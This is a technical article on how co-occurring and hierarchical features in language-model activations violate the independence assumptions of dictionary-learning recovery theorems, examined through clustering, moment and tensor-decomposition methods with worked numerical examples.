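# Co-occurring and hierarchical language-model features and the independence assumptions of dictionary learning

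## Sparse features, supports and the independence assumption

Dictionary learning, or sparse coding, is the task of learning a set of directions from data so that each data vector can be described as a sum of a few of them. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in the 1990s to study patches of images. Researchers now also apply it to language models. They take an activation, the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text, and try to break it into parts with a recognisable meaning, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". Since 2012 theorists have proved that several algorithms find the true directions, given enough samples. Most of those proofs assume that the directions present in any one sample occur together roughly at random. This assumption fails for text because, for example, a text about jazz is also about music.

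### The generative model

The standard model is y = Ax, where y is one activation, a vector of n numbers. A is the dictionary, a matrix whose m columns A₁, …, Aₘ (its atoms) are unit vectors in n dimensions. The vector x holds m coefficients, nearly all of them zero, so y is a weighted sum of the few columns with non-zero coefficients. A *feature* is the direction of one of these columns, active on some inputs and inactive on most. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist inside a language model.

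Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Its activation should contain features for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. These are only a few of a very large number of possible features. Activations have a few thousand dimensions and there are many more concepts than that, so m exceeds n and the dictionary is overcomplete. Interpretability researchers call this superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The headline also shows the difficulty with assuming that features are independent, since a feature for Djokovic will seldom be active when the one for tennis is not.

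We can draw x in two steps, as in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018). The first step picks the support, the set of at most k features active in the sample. The second draws a coefficient for each of them from a value distribution. Features can depend on each other in either step, and the tennis example concerns only the first.

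Theorists usually assume that nonzero coefficients are distributed symmetrically around zero, with magnitudes between 1 and some constant C. For language models, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that they are non-negative, because the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent a very different or even contradictory concept. The choice affects how co-occurrence appears in the statistics. If the signs are random and independent, the product of two coefficients averages to zero however often the features occur together, and their association appears only in higher moments, such as the average product of their squares. If the coefficients are non-negative, the association already appears in their covariance.

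### Incoherence and identifiability

Nearly every theorem in the area restricts the geometry of A. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) calls a dictionary μ-incoherent if the inner product of any two columns is at most μ/√n. Random directions satisfy this with μ around √(log m). In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random directions has a typical magnitude of 1/64, or about 0.016.

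To see what incoherence is good for, take the inner product of a sample with one column:

⟨Aᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩, summing over the other active features j.

The first term is the coefficient of interest and the rest is interference. Each of the at most k interfering terms has size at most about μ/√n, so their total is small when k is well below √n/μ. The inner product is then near zero when feature i is absent and near xᵢ when it is present. This is why so many results stop at a sparsity of about √n.

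Incoherence restricts the directions of features but not which features are active together. Without some limit on co-activation, the dictionary may not be identifiable, meaning that more than one dictionary fits the data. (Dictionaries that differ only in the order, sign or scale of their columns count as the same, because adjusting the coefficients to match leaves y unchanged.) Suppose two orthogonal features are always active together, each with coefficient +1 or −1. Their joint contribution is then ±(A₁ + A₂) or ±(A₁ − A₂). A dictionary that replaces A₁ and A₂ with their normalised sum and difference reproduces every sample exactly, using one active column where the true dictionary uses two. Any method that favours sparse descriptions will therefore return the wrong pair, and more data will not help. Peng and colleagues point out more generally that features which co-occur exactly cannot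 be disentangled.

Perfect reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of having found the features, and Shi and colleagues warn that this is true across the field. They add that a recovery theorem applies to model activations only if the activations satisfy its assumptions, or if a further result covers the case where they don't. Chen and colleagues also use a looser criterion, ε-identifiability, which allows a rival dictionary to split one true feature into several columns, as long as some non-negative combination of those columns points in almost exactly the same direction as the true feature.

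### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In practice the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Wy + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and its decoder computes a reconstruction ŷ = Dz + c. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

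‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by a constant λ, which pushes most of them to zero. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies this objective with the decoder columns held at unit length. Without such a constraint, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and scaling up D, without making z sparser. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents.

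*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) gives Olshausen and Field's original objective in the same two parts, reconstruction error and a penalty that encourages sparse coefficients. But sparse coding can search for the best coefficients separately for each sample, while an SAE must compute them all with one linear map and a ReLU.

Neither term contains the true A, so a latent is at best an estimate of a feature. The researcher chooses the number of latents, since nobody knows m. An SAE that does well on this objective reconstructs the activations with a low sparsity penalty, but whether its latents match the features depends on the data. They can match when the features are independent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on four orthogonal features that fired independently, and it learned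 one latent for each feature, in the same direction. Dorrell reaches a compatible result by analyzing the objective itself, showing that sparse independent features form a stable optimum.

### Support assumptions, from strong to weak

The simplest assumption is that features are fully independent, each active with probability k/m regardless of the others. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014) assume this for most of *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, and remark that pairwise independence is enough if sums of the coefficients also stay close to their averages. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a recent theory of when SAEs recover features, still assumes that features are independent and identically distributed. A similar assumption is that exactly k of the m features are active, chosen uniformly at random. Knowing that one feature is active then very slightly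 lowers the probability that any other is active, from k/m to (k − 1)/(m − 1).

A looser condition is τ-negative correlation, which Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan define for the random part of their data. For every feature i and every set S of other features, with S no larger than order log m,

P(i active | all of S active) ≤ τk/m.

The name is a little misleading, because positive correlation is allowed as long as it raises a feature's probability by no more than the constant factor τ over the baseline k/m.

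Approximate ℓ-wise independence is weaker still. In the 2013 paper, Arora and colleagues require only that the probability of any ℓ features being active together is at most cˡ times the product of their separate probabilities, for a constant c and a fixed ℓ such as 3. τ-negative correlation implies a bound of this kind, which follows from multiplying the conditional probabilities one feature at a time. The converse is false, because three features can be active together only rarely even if the third is always active when any two are. For pairs, the two conditions are nearly equivalent.

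Both are upper bounds, so they allow features that never occur together. Arora and colleagues (2015) require every pair to be active together with probability of order k²/m², which bounds co-occurrence from below as well as above. They suggest that casual readers imagine independent coordinates, and they justify models of this sort by the original aim of sparse coding, which was to find a code whose coordinates are almost independent. That justification seems reasonable for an image code that one is free to design, but less obviously so for features that a language model already has.

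The algorithms mostly group samples that share a feature or extract directions from averages over many samples. They rely on two features occurring together far more rarely than either occurs, which is one reason for all these conditions. Chen and colleagues assume no random model of the support, but their theorem directly requires the largest value of P(j active | i active), over all pairs, to be far below 1/√m.

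### A parent and a child in numbers

In an example with m = 10,000 features, of which k = 100 are active in a typical sample, the average feature is active on 1% of samples. One feature, the parent, is active on exactly 1% of samples, and another, the child, is active on 0.5%.

Suppose one feature is active on 1% of samples and another on 0.5%. If they are independent, both are active on 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005% of samples, or 50 in a million. Now suppose the rarer feature is the child in a strict hierarchy, so it is never active without its parent (Chanin and colleagues define hierarchy this way). Both are then active whenever the child is, on 0.5% of samples, or 5,000 in a million. The *lift* of a pair is the frequency with which both are active divided by the product of their separate frequencies. In this hierarchy, the lift is 100.

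| Relation between parent and child | Both active, per million samples | P(parent \| child) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Soft hierarchy (80% of child samples include the parent) | 4,000 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Strict hierarchy | 5,000 | 1 | 100 |

Lift is symmetric in the two features, unlike conditional probability. In the strict case, P(parent | child) is 1 while P(child | parent) is 0.5.

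Under the assumptions above, the strict pair needs τ of at least 100, or c of at least 10. The lift of a strict hierarchy is always 1 divided by the parent's frequency. For a parent of average frequency, this is m/k, which grows as the dictionary grows relative to the number of active features, so a theorem that holds for any fixed τ does not cover it.

The 2013 paper by Arora and colleagues has a second theorem that lets the lift of a pair grow as a small power of n, at a cost in sparsity: leaving constants aside, k can be no larger than n to the power ¼, divided by the square root of μ times the permitted lift. With n = 4,096, μ = 1 and a lift of 100, that comes to 8/10. The theorem would not have room for a single active feature, let alone a hundred. (Even without any hierarchy, k = 100 is more than the incoherence-based theorems allow in so few dimensions. The numbers are there to make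 the ratios easy, and the ratios depend only on the frequencies.)

Two features can have a small lift and still be strongly dependent. A parent active on a quarter of all samples has a lift of only 4 with each of its strict children, yet P(parent | child) is 1. Chen and colleagues' condition caps the conditional probability itself, so it fails for every strict hierarchy, whatever the frequencies. With 10,000 features, the cap is well below 0.01.

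The same hierarchy can also make features co-occur less often than independence predicts. Suppose the parent has two children that are each active on 0.5% of samples but never together, just as a word cannot begin with both "sh" and "st". Independence predicts that both will be active in 25 samples per million, but the actual number is zero, so their lift is 0. Such siblings satisfy every upper bound on co-occurrence but violate the two-sided condition of 2015.

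### Unprovable or unrecoverable

Such structure may merely defeat particular proofs, or it may make the features impossible to recover by any method. The two features that always fire together show that the second can happen. A strict hierarchy is less extreme, since the parent is sometimes active alone, and it leads to a partial ambiguity that Peng and colleagues write down. With non-negative coefficients, for parent p, child c and any λ ≥ 0,

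xₚAₚ + x꜀A꜀ = (xₚ + λx꜀)Aₚ + x꜀(A꜀ − λAₚ).

The right-hand side replaces the child's direction with a tilted one and increases the parent's coefficient to compensate. Both sides use the same number of active columns, and each coefficient on the right is positive on exactly the same samples as the original. Sparsity and sign alone therefore do not determine the child's direction. Whether this counts as recovering the feature depends on whether the goal is to find its direction or to identify when it is active.

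Chanin and colleagues found that hierarchy leads to absorption, in which the parent's latent does not fire on inputs where the child's does. Dorrell proves that at an optimum of the dictionary-learning objective, no latent is active only when another is active. A faithful latent for a strict child would have to be active only when its parent's latent is, so a better optimiser would not restore this pattern. But the failure of SAEs does not settle whether the data determine the right dictionary. Even if only one dictionary with the right properties fits the data, the objective may have its minimum elsewhere, and a method with a different objective might still find that dictionary.

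## Recovery by clustering samples that share a feature

If we knew the dictionary, we could usually work out which features are active in a sample, and if we knew that, we could solve for the dictionary. We start with neither, so most practical methods guess one and then alternate between the two. In their 2013 paper on incoherent dictionaries, Arora and colleagues cluster the samples before estimating any directions. For each feature i, their algorithm finds the cluster Cᵢ of all samples in which i is active. It then estimates each feature's direction from its cluster. Clusters overlap, since a sample with k active features belongs to k of them.

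Unlike an SAE, this method has no sparsity penalty that would favor turning off a parent feature. But hierarchy changes how the supports of different samples overlap, and the method depends entirely on that overlap.

### The overlap graph

The algorithm starts by comparing samples in pairs. For y = Ax and y′ = Ax′,

⟨y, y′⟩ = Σ xᵢx′ⱼ⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩, summing over i active in y and j active in y′.

If two samples share one feature i, their inner product contains the term xᵢx′ᵢ, whose magnitude is at least 1 in this model. The remaining terms are interference between different columns. The algorithm joins two samples with an edge when the magnitude of their inner product exceeds ½.

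There are up to k² interference terms, each of size at most μ/√n. If the coefficients have random signs, the terms mostly cancel and their total is around kμ/√n. An edge then reliably indicates a shared feature as long as k is below √n/(μ log n), up to a constant. If all coefficients are positive, the terms may add up to k²μ/√n, and the guarantee stops near k = n^¼/√μ. For n = 4,096, μ = 1 and k = 10, the two figures are about 0.16 and 1.6, and only the first is below ½. (When the directions are random, their inner products have mixed signs and the interference is usually closer to the smaller figure. The theorem has to cover every incoherent dictionary.)

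By comparison, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 to 128 active latents on embeddings of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so √n is about 55 and 64.

The absence of false edges depends on incoherence and, for the larger limit, on random signs. This part of the proof still holds for hierarchical features because it doesn't depend on which features occur together. But the graph can miss edges when two samples share both a parent and a child. If the coefficients are ±1, the samples' inner product is near 2, 0 or −2, and it is near 0 half the time.

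### Pairs that isolate one feature

An edge between samples u and v indicates that they share a feature, but not which one. An edge between u and w may come from a different feature. To find out whether all three samples share a feature, the algorithm counts their common neighbours, the samples with an edge to all three.

If all three contain feature i, most other samples containing i are common neighbours, and these make up at least k/2m of all samples. If the three have no feature in common, a common neighbour has to overlap them in at least two different features. Under random supports, the probability of that is at most

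k⁶/m³ + 3k³(a + b + c)/m²,

where a, b and c are the numbers of features that each pair shares. With m = 10,000 and k = 10, a triple with a common feature has at least 500 common neighbours per million samples. A triple in which u shares one feature with v and another with w has at most 61.

Arora and colleagues call u and v an identifying pair for i if i is the only feature they share. With p samples in total, the clustering goes as follows:

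1. Pick a random edge (u, v).
2. Collect every sample w for which u, v and w have at least pk/10m common neighbours.
3. Repeat this about m log² m times, which is enough to hit an identifying pair for every feature.
4. Discard any set whose starting pair also lies in a strictly smaller set.

An identifying pair for i produces exactly Cᵢ. A pair that shares both i and j produces the union of Cᵢ and Cⱼ, which the last step removes because an identifying pair for i has produced Cᵢ, a smaller set that contains both samples. This step therefore relies on every feature having identifying pairs. Such pairs are common when supports are random, because two samples that share any feature have a constant probability of sharing only one.

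### From clusters to directions

The paper gives two ways to recover a dictionary column from a cluster. One is to average the cluster's samples. If the coefficients of the other features have mean zero, the samples with xᵢ > 0 average to a positive multiple of Aᵢ. The algorithm must first separate these samples from those with xᵢ < 0, which would otherwise cancel them. To do this, it uses pairs of samples whose only common cluster is Cᵢ. Such a pair shares only feature i, so its inner product has the same sign as xᵢx′ᵢ.

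The alternative is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which returns the direction along which the cluster's samples have the largest mean square. It works even when the coefficients don't average to zero. However, adding samples does not reduce its error below the larger of μk/√n and √(k/m), up to a constant.

Arora and colleagues prove that the method, with the averaging estimator and a final refinement, recovers the dictionary to any accuracy in polynomial time when k is at most a constant times the smaller of m^⅖ and √n/(μ log n). Comparing ℓ samples at a time instead of three replaces the m^⅖ limit with m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)), which approaches √m as ℓ grows. Two random supports of size k share k²/m features on average, and in their 2014 paper they describe the need to keep this number bounded as a fundamental limitation of the technique.

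The 2013 theorem needs the approximate ℓ-wise independence introduced earlier. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan write it with one baseline frequency k/m for all features, so that for a constant τ, any ℓ of them are all active with probability at most

τ^ℓ(k/m)^ℓ.

The proof uses this, for example, in the lower bound on common neighbours. A sample containing i should contain none of the other features of u, v and w. There are at most 3k of those, and each co-occurs with i with probability at most about τ²k/m, so the chance that the sample contains any of them is at most about 3τ²k²/m. This bound has to stay below ½.

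For the strict pair in the standing example, the condition for ℓ = 2 becomes 0.005 ≤ τ² × 0.0001, so τ must be at least √50, or about 7.1. This is lower than the earlier figure of 10 because that figure used the features' actual frequencies, and the child here is rarer than average. If the child has a strict child of its own, active on 0.25% of samples, all three are active together that often, and τ must be at least 13.6.

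The constant of 7 is √(m/2k). Substituting this for τ in 3τ²k²/m gives 3k/2, which is more than ½ for every k, so neither a larger dictionary nor sparser samples would make the argument work.

### Nested clusters

Any two samples that share a strict child also share its parent, so the child has no identifying pair. Starting from two samples that contain the child, the algorithm collects every sample that contains the parent. This gives the parent's cluster. The algorithm never outputs the child's cluster, which is a subset of it. Comparing more than two samples doesn't help, because the parent is in all of them. For the same reason, the child violates the singleton intersection property used in identifiability theorems. In a deeper hierarchy, starting from two samples that share any descendant produces the cluster of the topmost feature.

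The parent is easier to recover. Half of its samples contain the child, so two of them both contain the child with probability ¼. Ignoring other features, the remaining three quarters of pairs share only the parent. Having several mutually exclusive children makes recovery easier still. If every parent sample contains exactly one of ten equally common children, 90% of pairs share only the parent. Even if the algorithm somehow produced the child's cluster as well, the last clean-up step would keep the parent's, because the two samples that started the parent's cluster would not both lie in the child's.

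A soft hierarchy breaks a different step, the count of common neighbours. In the example where the parent accompanies 80% of the child's samples, two child samples both contain the parent with probability 0.64, so 36% of pairs could isolate the child. Suppose u and v contain the child but not the parent, and w contains the parent but not the child. Then w shares no feature with u or v, but every sample with both features has an edge to all three. There are 4,000 such samples per million, against a threshold of k/10m, or 1,000 per million. If the two features were independent, there would be 50. So w wrongly joins the child's cluster. Pairs that isolate the parent likewise pull in child samples, and both features end up with the same merged set. The paper's trimming step removes samples with few neighbours inside the set, but it doesn't remove w, which neighbours all the other parent samples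 there.

(As before, k = 100 is more than the theorem allows, and the counts only isolate the effect of the parent and child.)

Larger groups merge in the same way. Suppose one kind of event occurs in 1% of samples and has five features, each active in 90% of the events with non-negative coefficients. Two event samples share exactly one of these features only about 0.5% of the time. Even then, a typical third event sample contains four or five of the features and overlaps with nearly every other event sample, so counting common neighbours puts all the event samples in one cluster. The cluster's average points along the sum of the five feature directions, which has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each if they are orthogonal. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan warn more generally that, with arbitrary supports, clusters may become too noisy to give good estimates or may produce spurious columns.

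### What the child's cluster would return

Even if someone labels the samples by hand to obtain the child feature's cluster, the value distribution determines whether the cluster's average gives the right direction.

With sign-symmetric values, the parent's coefficient is positive in half of the samples where the child's is positive and negative in the other half. Averaging these samples cancels the parent and gives a multiple of A꜀, as it should. But the paper's averaging estimator cannot identify these samples, because it determines signs from pairs that share the child's cluster and no other, and every pair in the child's cluster is also in the parent's. The procedure as written therefore averages almost the whole cluster with mixed signs, which produces noise.

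Inner products would not separate the samples by the child's sign. With values of ±1, the inner product of two samples is near 2 only if they match in both the parent's sign and the child's. Grouping samples this way gives averages along Aₚ + A꜀ or Aₚ − A꜀, the same wrong pair that fits two features that always fire together. The SVD also fails, because the parent and child contribute the same amount to the mean square, so every direction in their plane fits equally well. If the parent's coefficients are larger, the SVD returns the parent. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every feature except the shared one is present in a cluster with probability about k/m. Here the parent is present with probability 1.

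When coefficients are non-negative, as in SAEs, there are no signs to find, but the contributions of other features no longer cancel in the cluster average. After subtracting the data mean, the average over the child's cluster is close to A꜀ + Aₚ when both coefficients equal 1. If the two directions are orthogonal, this average is 45° from the child's direction. In the soft hierarchy, the parent has weight 0.79 and the error is 38°. The parent's estimate also tilts toward the child, because half of the samples in the parent's cluster contain the child.

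| Cluster and estimator, strict hierarchy | Sign-symmetric values (±1) | Non-negative values (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Child, average | Correct if the signs are known; noise with the paper's procedure | A꜀ + Aₚ, off by 45° |
| Child, SVD | Any direction in the plane of parent and child | A꜀ + Aₚ, off by 45° |
| Parent, average | Correct | Aₚ + ½A꜀, off by 27° |
| Parent, SVD | Correct | Off by 32° |

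The table counts only these two features, takes their directions as orthogonal and assumes that the cluster is known.

For values with a non-zero mean, Arora and colleagues suggest taking the difference between the averages of the samples with positive and negative coefficients, but non-negative data has no samples with negative coefficients. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, point out that subtracting one sample from another always makes the values symmetric, although it doubles the number of active features. This restores the cancellation when supports are random, but not in a strict hierarchy, where the child and its parent come from the same sample and so enter the difference with the same sign. Among differences in which the child is positive, the parent's coefficient still averages about 0.995.

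The refinement step can't be relied on to correct this error, because its proof assumes a starting estimate within a distance of 1/(100k) of the true column, and an error of 45° is a distance of 0.77. Under absorption, a child's latent also points along A꜀ + Aₚ, but here averaging alone produces that direction.

### Two other correlation methods

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) independently published a similar method at about the same time, in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*. They build the same kind of graph, take each edge as a pair of anchors and collect the anchors' common neighbours. They then divide those neighbours into pairs and check whether more than 61/64 of the pairs have an edge. If so, they conclude that the anchors share a single feature, and an SVD of the neighbours gives its column. The number of samples they need grows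 almost linearly with m, compared with roughly m² for Arora and colleagues when k is small, but they assume uniformly random supports and a sparsity of order n^¼ or less.

Their check works because anchors that share two unrelated features have some neighbours that contain only one feature and some that contain only the other, and many of these neighbours have no edge between them. In a strict hierarchy, no sample contains the child without the parent. All the neighbours of two child anchors therefore contain the parent and, with values of ±1, all have edges to one another, so the check passes when it should fail. The SVD then returns the parent's direction tilted by 22.5° towards A꜀ or −A꜀, and if the tolerance for duplicates is small, the algorithm keeps these tilted directions as extra columns.

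Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026) describe a related method in *Iterative Atom Refinement* that does not use the graph. It starts from a random direction, selects the fraction 1/m of samples with the largest inner products with that direction, averages them, and repeats with the average as the new direction. They prove that this isolates a single feature after three rounds if the dictionary is orthogonal, the coefficients are 0 or 1, and the dataset contains every possible support of size k exactly once. In experiments, the method found all 500 features of a dictionary from 0.05% of such a dataset.

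The proof compares two features by swapping them. For every sample that contains the second feature but not the first, the dataset has a matching sample that contains the first but not the second. In a strict hierarchy, a sample that contains the parent but not the child has no such match, because the matching sample would contain the child without the parent. Each new direction the algorithm computes is a sum of columns weighted by how often their features occur in the selected samples. The parent occurs there at least as often as the child, so the child's weight can never exceed the parent's, and no number of restarts will isolate the child.

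### The dependence that the method tolerates

The support condition permits moderate positive dependence as well as mutual exclusion. With τ = 2, two features of average frequency may be active together in up to 400 samples per million, rather than the 100 expected under independence, so each is active in up to 4% of the samples that contain the other.

More generally, two samples that contain feature i share, on average, Σ P(j active | i active)² other features, where the sum runs over all j ≠ i. There are many identifying pairs when this sum is well below 1. The support condition keeps it below about τ²k²/m, but if i is a strict child, the parent's term alone is 1. The common-neighbour count sets a separate limit. In the standing example, the parent and child stay below the threshold as long as the parent is active in less than 20% of the child's samples.

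Arora and colleagues remark that their clustering argument still works under significant positive correlation if two samples are about k times less likely to share several features than to share one. This condition has to hold for each feature separately, because a single strict parent-child pair among 10,000 features barely changes the average over all samples, but its child still can't be recovered.

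Their second theorem, which allows lifts to grow with n, also drops most of the assumptions about values. Coefficients may have a non-zero mean and depend on one another, so the theorem covers non-negative data. It relies on the SVD, and its error bound is of order k/n^¼ times the square root of μ and the permitted lift. With n = 4,096, μ = 1 and no excess co-occurrence, that is k/8. The theorem's sparsity limit still excludes the strict pair in the standing example.

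## Recovery by moments and tensor decomposition

Moment methods compute averages over all samples and recover the feature directions from them. They don't have to decide which samples contain a feature, the step at which clustering loses a strict child. Each feature contributes its own term to the averages, and if supports are random, the contributions of different features separate almost cleanly. The terms that mix them depend directly on how often two features are active together.

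### A matrix weighted by two samples

In their 2015 paper, Arora and colleagues pick two samples u and v and average over fresh samples y:

M = E[⟨u, y⟩⟨v, y⟩ yyᵀ].

Without the two weights, M would be E[yyᵀ], which mixes all the features. The weights are large when y shares features with both u and v. If u and v share exactly one feature i, the samples containing i dominate the average, and M is close to a multiple of the rank-one matrix AᵢAᵢᵀ, whose top singular vector is Aᵢ.

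The algorithm tries random pairs. It keeps the top singular vector of M if the first singular value is at least of order k/m, the second is below order k/(m log m), and the vector is not close to one it has already kept. Arora and colleagues prove that this finds every column to within a distance of order 1/log n when the supports satisfy the two-sided condition on pairs. The algorithm needs roughly mk samples, and k can be as large as order √n/(μ log n). A separate iterative step then refines the estimates.

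To see what else M contains, let βᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, u⟩ and β′ᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, v⟩. As before, incoherence keeps βᵢ close to feature i's coefficient in u. Substituting y = Ax gives a sum of terms with four coefficients each. The values have mean zero and are independent once the support is fixed, so a term survives only if its coefficients pair up:

M = Σᵢ E[xᵢ⁴] βᵢβ′ᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ + Σ E[xᵢ²xⱼ²] (βᵢβ′ᵢ AⱼAⱼᵀ + βᵢβ′ⱼ AᵢAⱼᵀ + β′ᵢβⱼ AᵢAⱼᵀ), where the second sum runs over all i ≠ j.

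The first sum contains the term we want, and the second contains the cross-terms. The first cross-term, βᵢβ′ᵢAⱼAⱼᵀ, is the easiest to interpret. u and v share feature i, so the weights pick out samples that contain i. If those samples usually contain j as well, j's direction also shows up in the average.

Arora and colleagues scale the values so that E[xᵢ² | i active] = 1. The size of a cross-term relative to the feature's own second moment is then

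E[xᵢ²xⱼ²] / E[xᵢ²] = P(i and j active) / P(i active) = P(j active | i active).

With random supports, this is about k/m, or 0.01 in the running example. If i is a strict child of j, it is 1. The unwanted term is then as large as the wanted one, and more samples will not shrink it.

### What the matrix returns for a parent and child

Suppose both samples contain the parent, the child is present in half of the samples that contain the parent, values are ±1, and the two directions are orthogonal. If we ignore other features, M is a 2 × 2 matrix that we can work out by hand, with four cases to consider.

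| Contents of u and v | Share of pairs | Top direction of M | First singular value | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only in both | 25% | Parent | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Child in one of them | 50% | 32° from the parent | 0.013 | 0.0019 |
| Child in both, same relative sign | 12.5% | 38° from the parent, 52° from the child | 0.023 | 0.0022 |
| Child in both, opposite relative sign | 12.5% | Parent | 0.005 | 0 |

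If we take the constant in the algorithm's test as 1, the second singular value has to be below 0.0011, and only the last case passes. It does so for a neat reason. When u and v agree on the sign of the parent and disagree on the child's, the product of the weights is xₚ² − x꜀². This is 1 on samples with the parent alone and 0 on samples with both, so the average contains only the parent. (These are the same pairs whose inner product is near zero, for which the overlap graph draws no edge.)

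The method therefore recovers the parent, but no pair of samples returns the child. The child's direction appears in M only through samples that also contain the parent, and each of these samples contributes equally to both directions. As written, the loop stops only when it has m columns, so it would keep running. A threshold 2.5 times as high would also accept the two tilted directions.

The proof fails in more cases than the algorithm does. To bound the cross-terms, Arora and colleagues replace every P(i and j active) with the largest one, which they assume to be of order k²/m², here 0.0001. One strict pair raises that maximum to 0.005 and so weakens the bound for every feature. In the formula itself, though, the pair's cross-terms matter only when u or v contains one of the two features. Two samples that share an unrelated feature give almost the same matrix as they would without the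 strict pair. The bounds also use only the upper half of the two-sided condition, so siblings that never fire together don't weaken them.

The refinement step copes better still. Its systematic error for column i is

Σ P(j active | i active) ⟨Âⱼ, Aᵢ⟩ Âⱼ, summing over j ≠ i,

where Âⱼ is the current estimate of column j. Here the conditional probability comes multiplied by an inner product. If the parent's estimate is accurate and the two directions are random in 4,096 dimensions, the parent's term has size about 0.016, even though the probability is 1. The step also has to work out which features are active in each sample, and the proof that it does so correctly relies on incoherence and random signs but not on the distribution of supports. So a good estimate of a child would probably survive refinement. The difficulty is to get one.

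### Groups that fire together

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan point out a worse problem, which arises when a group T of features is active together most of the time. E[xᵢ²xⱼ²] is then comparable to E[xᵢ²] for every pair in the group, and M can be close to rank one along a direction that matches no column, such as the sum of the columns in T. A small second singular value is supposed to show that u and v isolated a single feature, but in this case it can occur when they did not.

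The simplest case is two orthogonal features that always fire together with values of ±1. When their relative sign is the same in u and v, M has rank exactly one, along A₁ + A₂ or A₁ − A₂. Random signs partly protect larger groups from this. For t features that always fire together, if all the signs in u match those in v, the second singular value is (t − 2)/(3t − 2) times the first. This ratio is zero for a pair but 0.23 for five features, so M is far from rank one in the larger group.

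Non-negative values remove this protection. If every coefficient in the group is 1, the group adds the same vector, the sum of its features, to each sample, and M has rank one along that sum however large the group is. In the earlier example of an event with five features, each active in 90% of events, the second singular value is about 1.4% of the first when u and v contain all five. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's semirandom algorithm therefore tests every candidate direction separately before accepting it.

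### From one matrix to a noisy tensor

M uses only part of the available information. The full set of fourth moments E[yₐy_by_cy_d] is a tensor, an array with four indices instead of a matrix's two, and M is what remains after filling two of the indices with u and v. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, work with the whole tensor, and with moments of a higher even degree d. For a unit vector w, they consider the polynomial

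P(w) = E⟨y, w⟩ᵈ.

Expanding P(w) gives pure terms E[xᵢᵈ]⟨Aᵢ, w⟩ᵈ and mixed terms that involve several features. If every E[xᵢᵈ] equals 1 and the mixed terms are small, P(w) is close to Σ⟨Aᵢ, w⟩ᵈ. Recovering the columns Aᵢ from an approximation to this sum is called noisy tensor decomposition.

The columns are recoverable because a high power suppresses all but the largest inner products:

Σ⟨Aᵢ, w⟩ᵈ ≤ maxᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, w⟩ᵈ⁻² · Σ⟨Aᵢ, w⟩².

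The last sum is at most σ, the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which measures overcompleteness (it equals m/n for an evenly spread dictionary). With σ = 2 and d = 20, the polynomial is at most 0.30 in any direction whose inner product with every column is at most 0.9, and at least 1 at each column. So for noiseless data, the polynomial's high points lie near the columns, even if the dictionary isn't incoherent.

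Barak and colleagues call a distribution of coefficients (d, τ)-nice if

- E[xᵢᵈ] = 1 for every feature i;
- E[xᵢ^(d/2) xⱼ^(d/2)] ≤ τ for every pair i ≠ j;
- E[x^α] = 0 for every non-square monomial x^α of degree at most d, meaning any product in which some coefficient has an odd power, such as x₁x₂ or x₁³x₂.

They also exclude distributions whose moments come almost entirely from extremely rare events.

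If all features are equally frequent and fire with the same strength, the second condition reduces to P(j active | i active) ≤ τ, an example that Schramm and Steurer (2017) give for d = 4 in *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning*. This condition relaxes the earlier ones. τ-negative correlation keeps the lift of a pair below a constant, whereas here the permitted lift can grow with m/k. If τ = 0.05, two features that are each active in 1% of samples may have a lift of up to 5, and two that are each active in 0.01% may have a lift of up to 500.

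The drawback is that the mixed terms don't vanish. They are part of the true moments, so collecting more samples doesn't remove them. In the worst case they change P(w) by up to τσᵈdᵈ. For a typical direction w, Σ⟨Aᵢ, w⟩ᵈ is only about m/n^(d/2), far smaller than any constant, so this error can be much larger than the signal in almost every direction. Barak and colleagues conclude that a local search would probably get stuck at peaks created by the error.

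### What the sum-of-squares step adds

We want to find all unit vectors w at which P(w) is close to its maximum, but maximising a high-degree polynomial is intractable in general. The sum-of-squares method solves an easier problem. It looks for a table of numbers that could be the averages of w₁, w₁w₂, w₁²w₃ and so on, up to some degree, if w were drawn at random from these vectors. The table must be consistent with w having length 1 and P(w) being large, and must give every squared polynomial a non-negative average. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, can find such a table. The result is called a pseudo-distribution because there may be no actual distribution with these averages.

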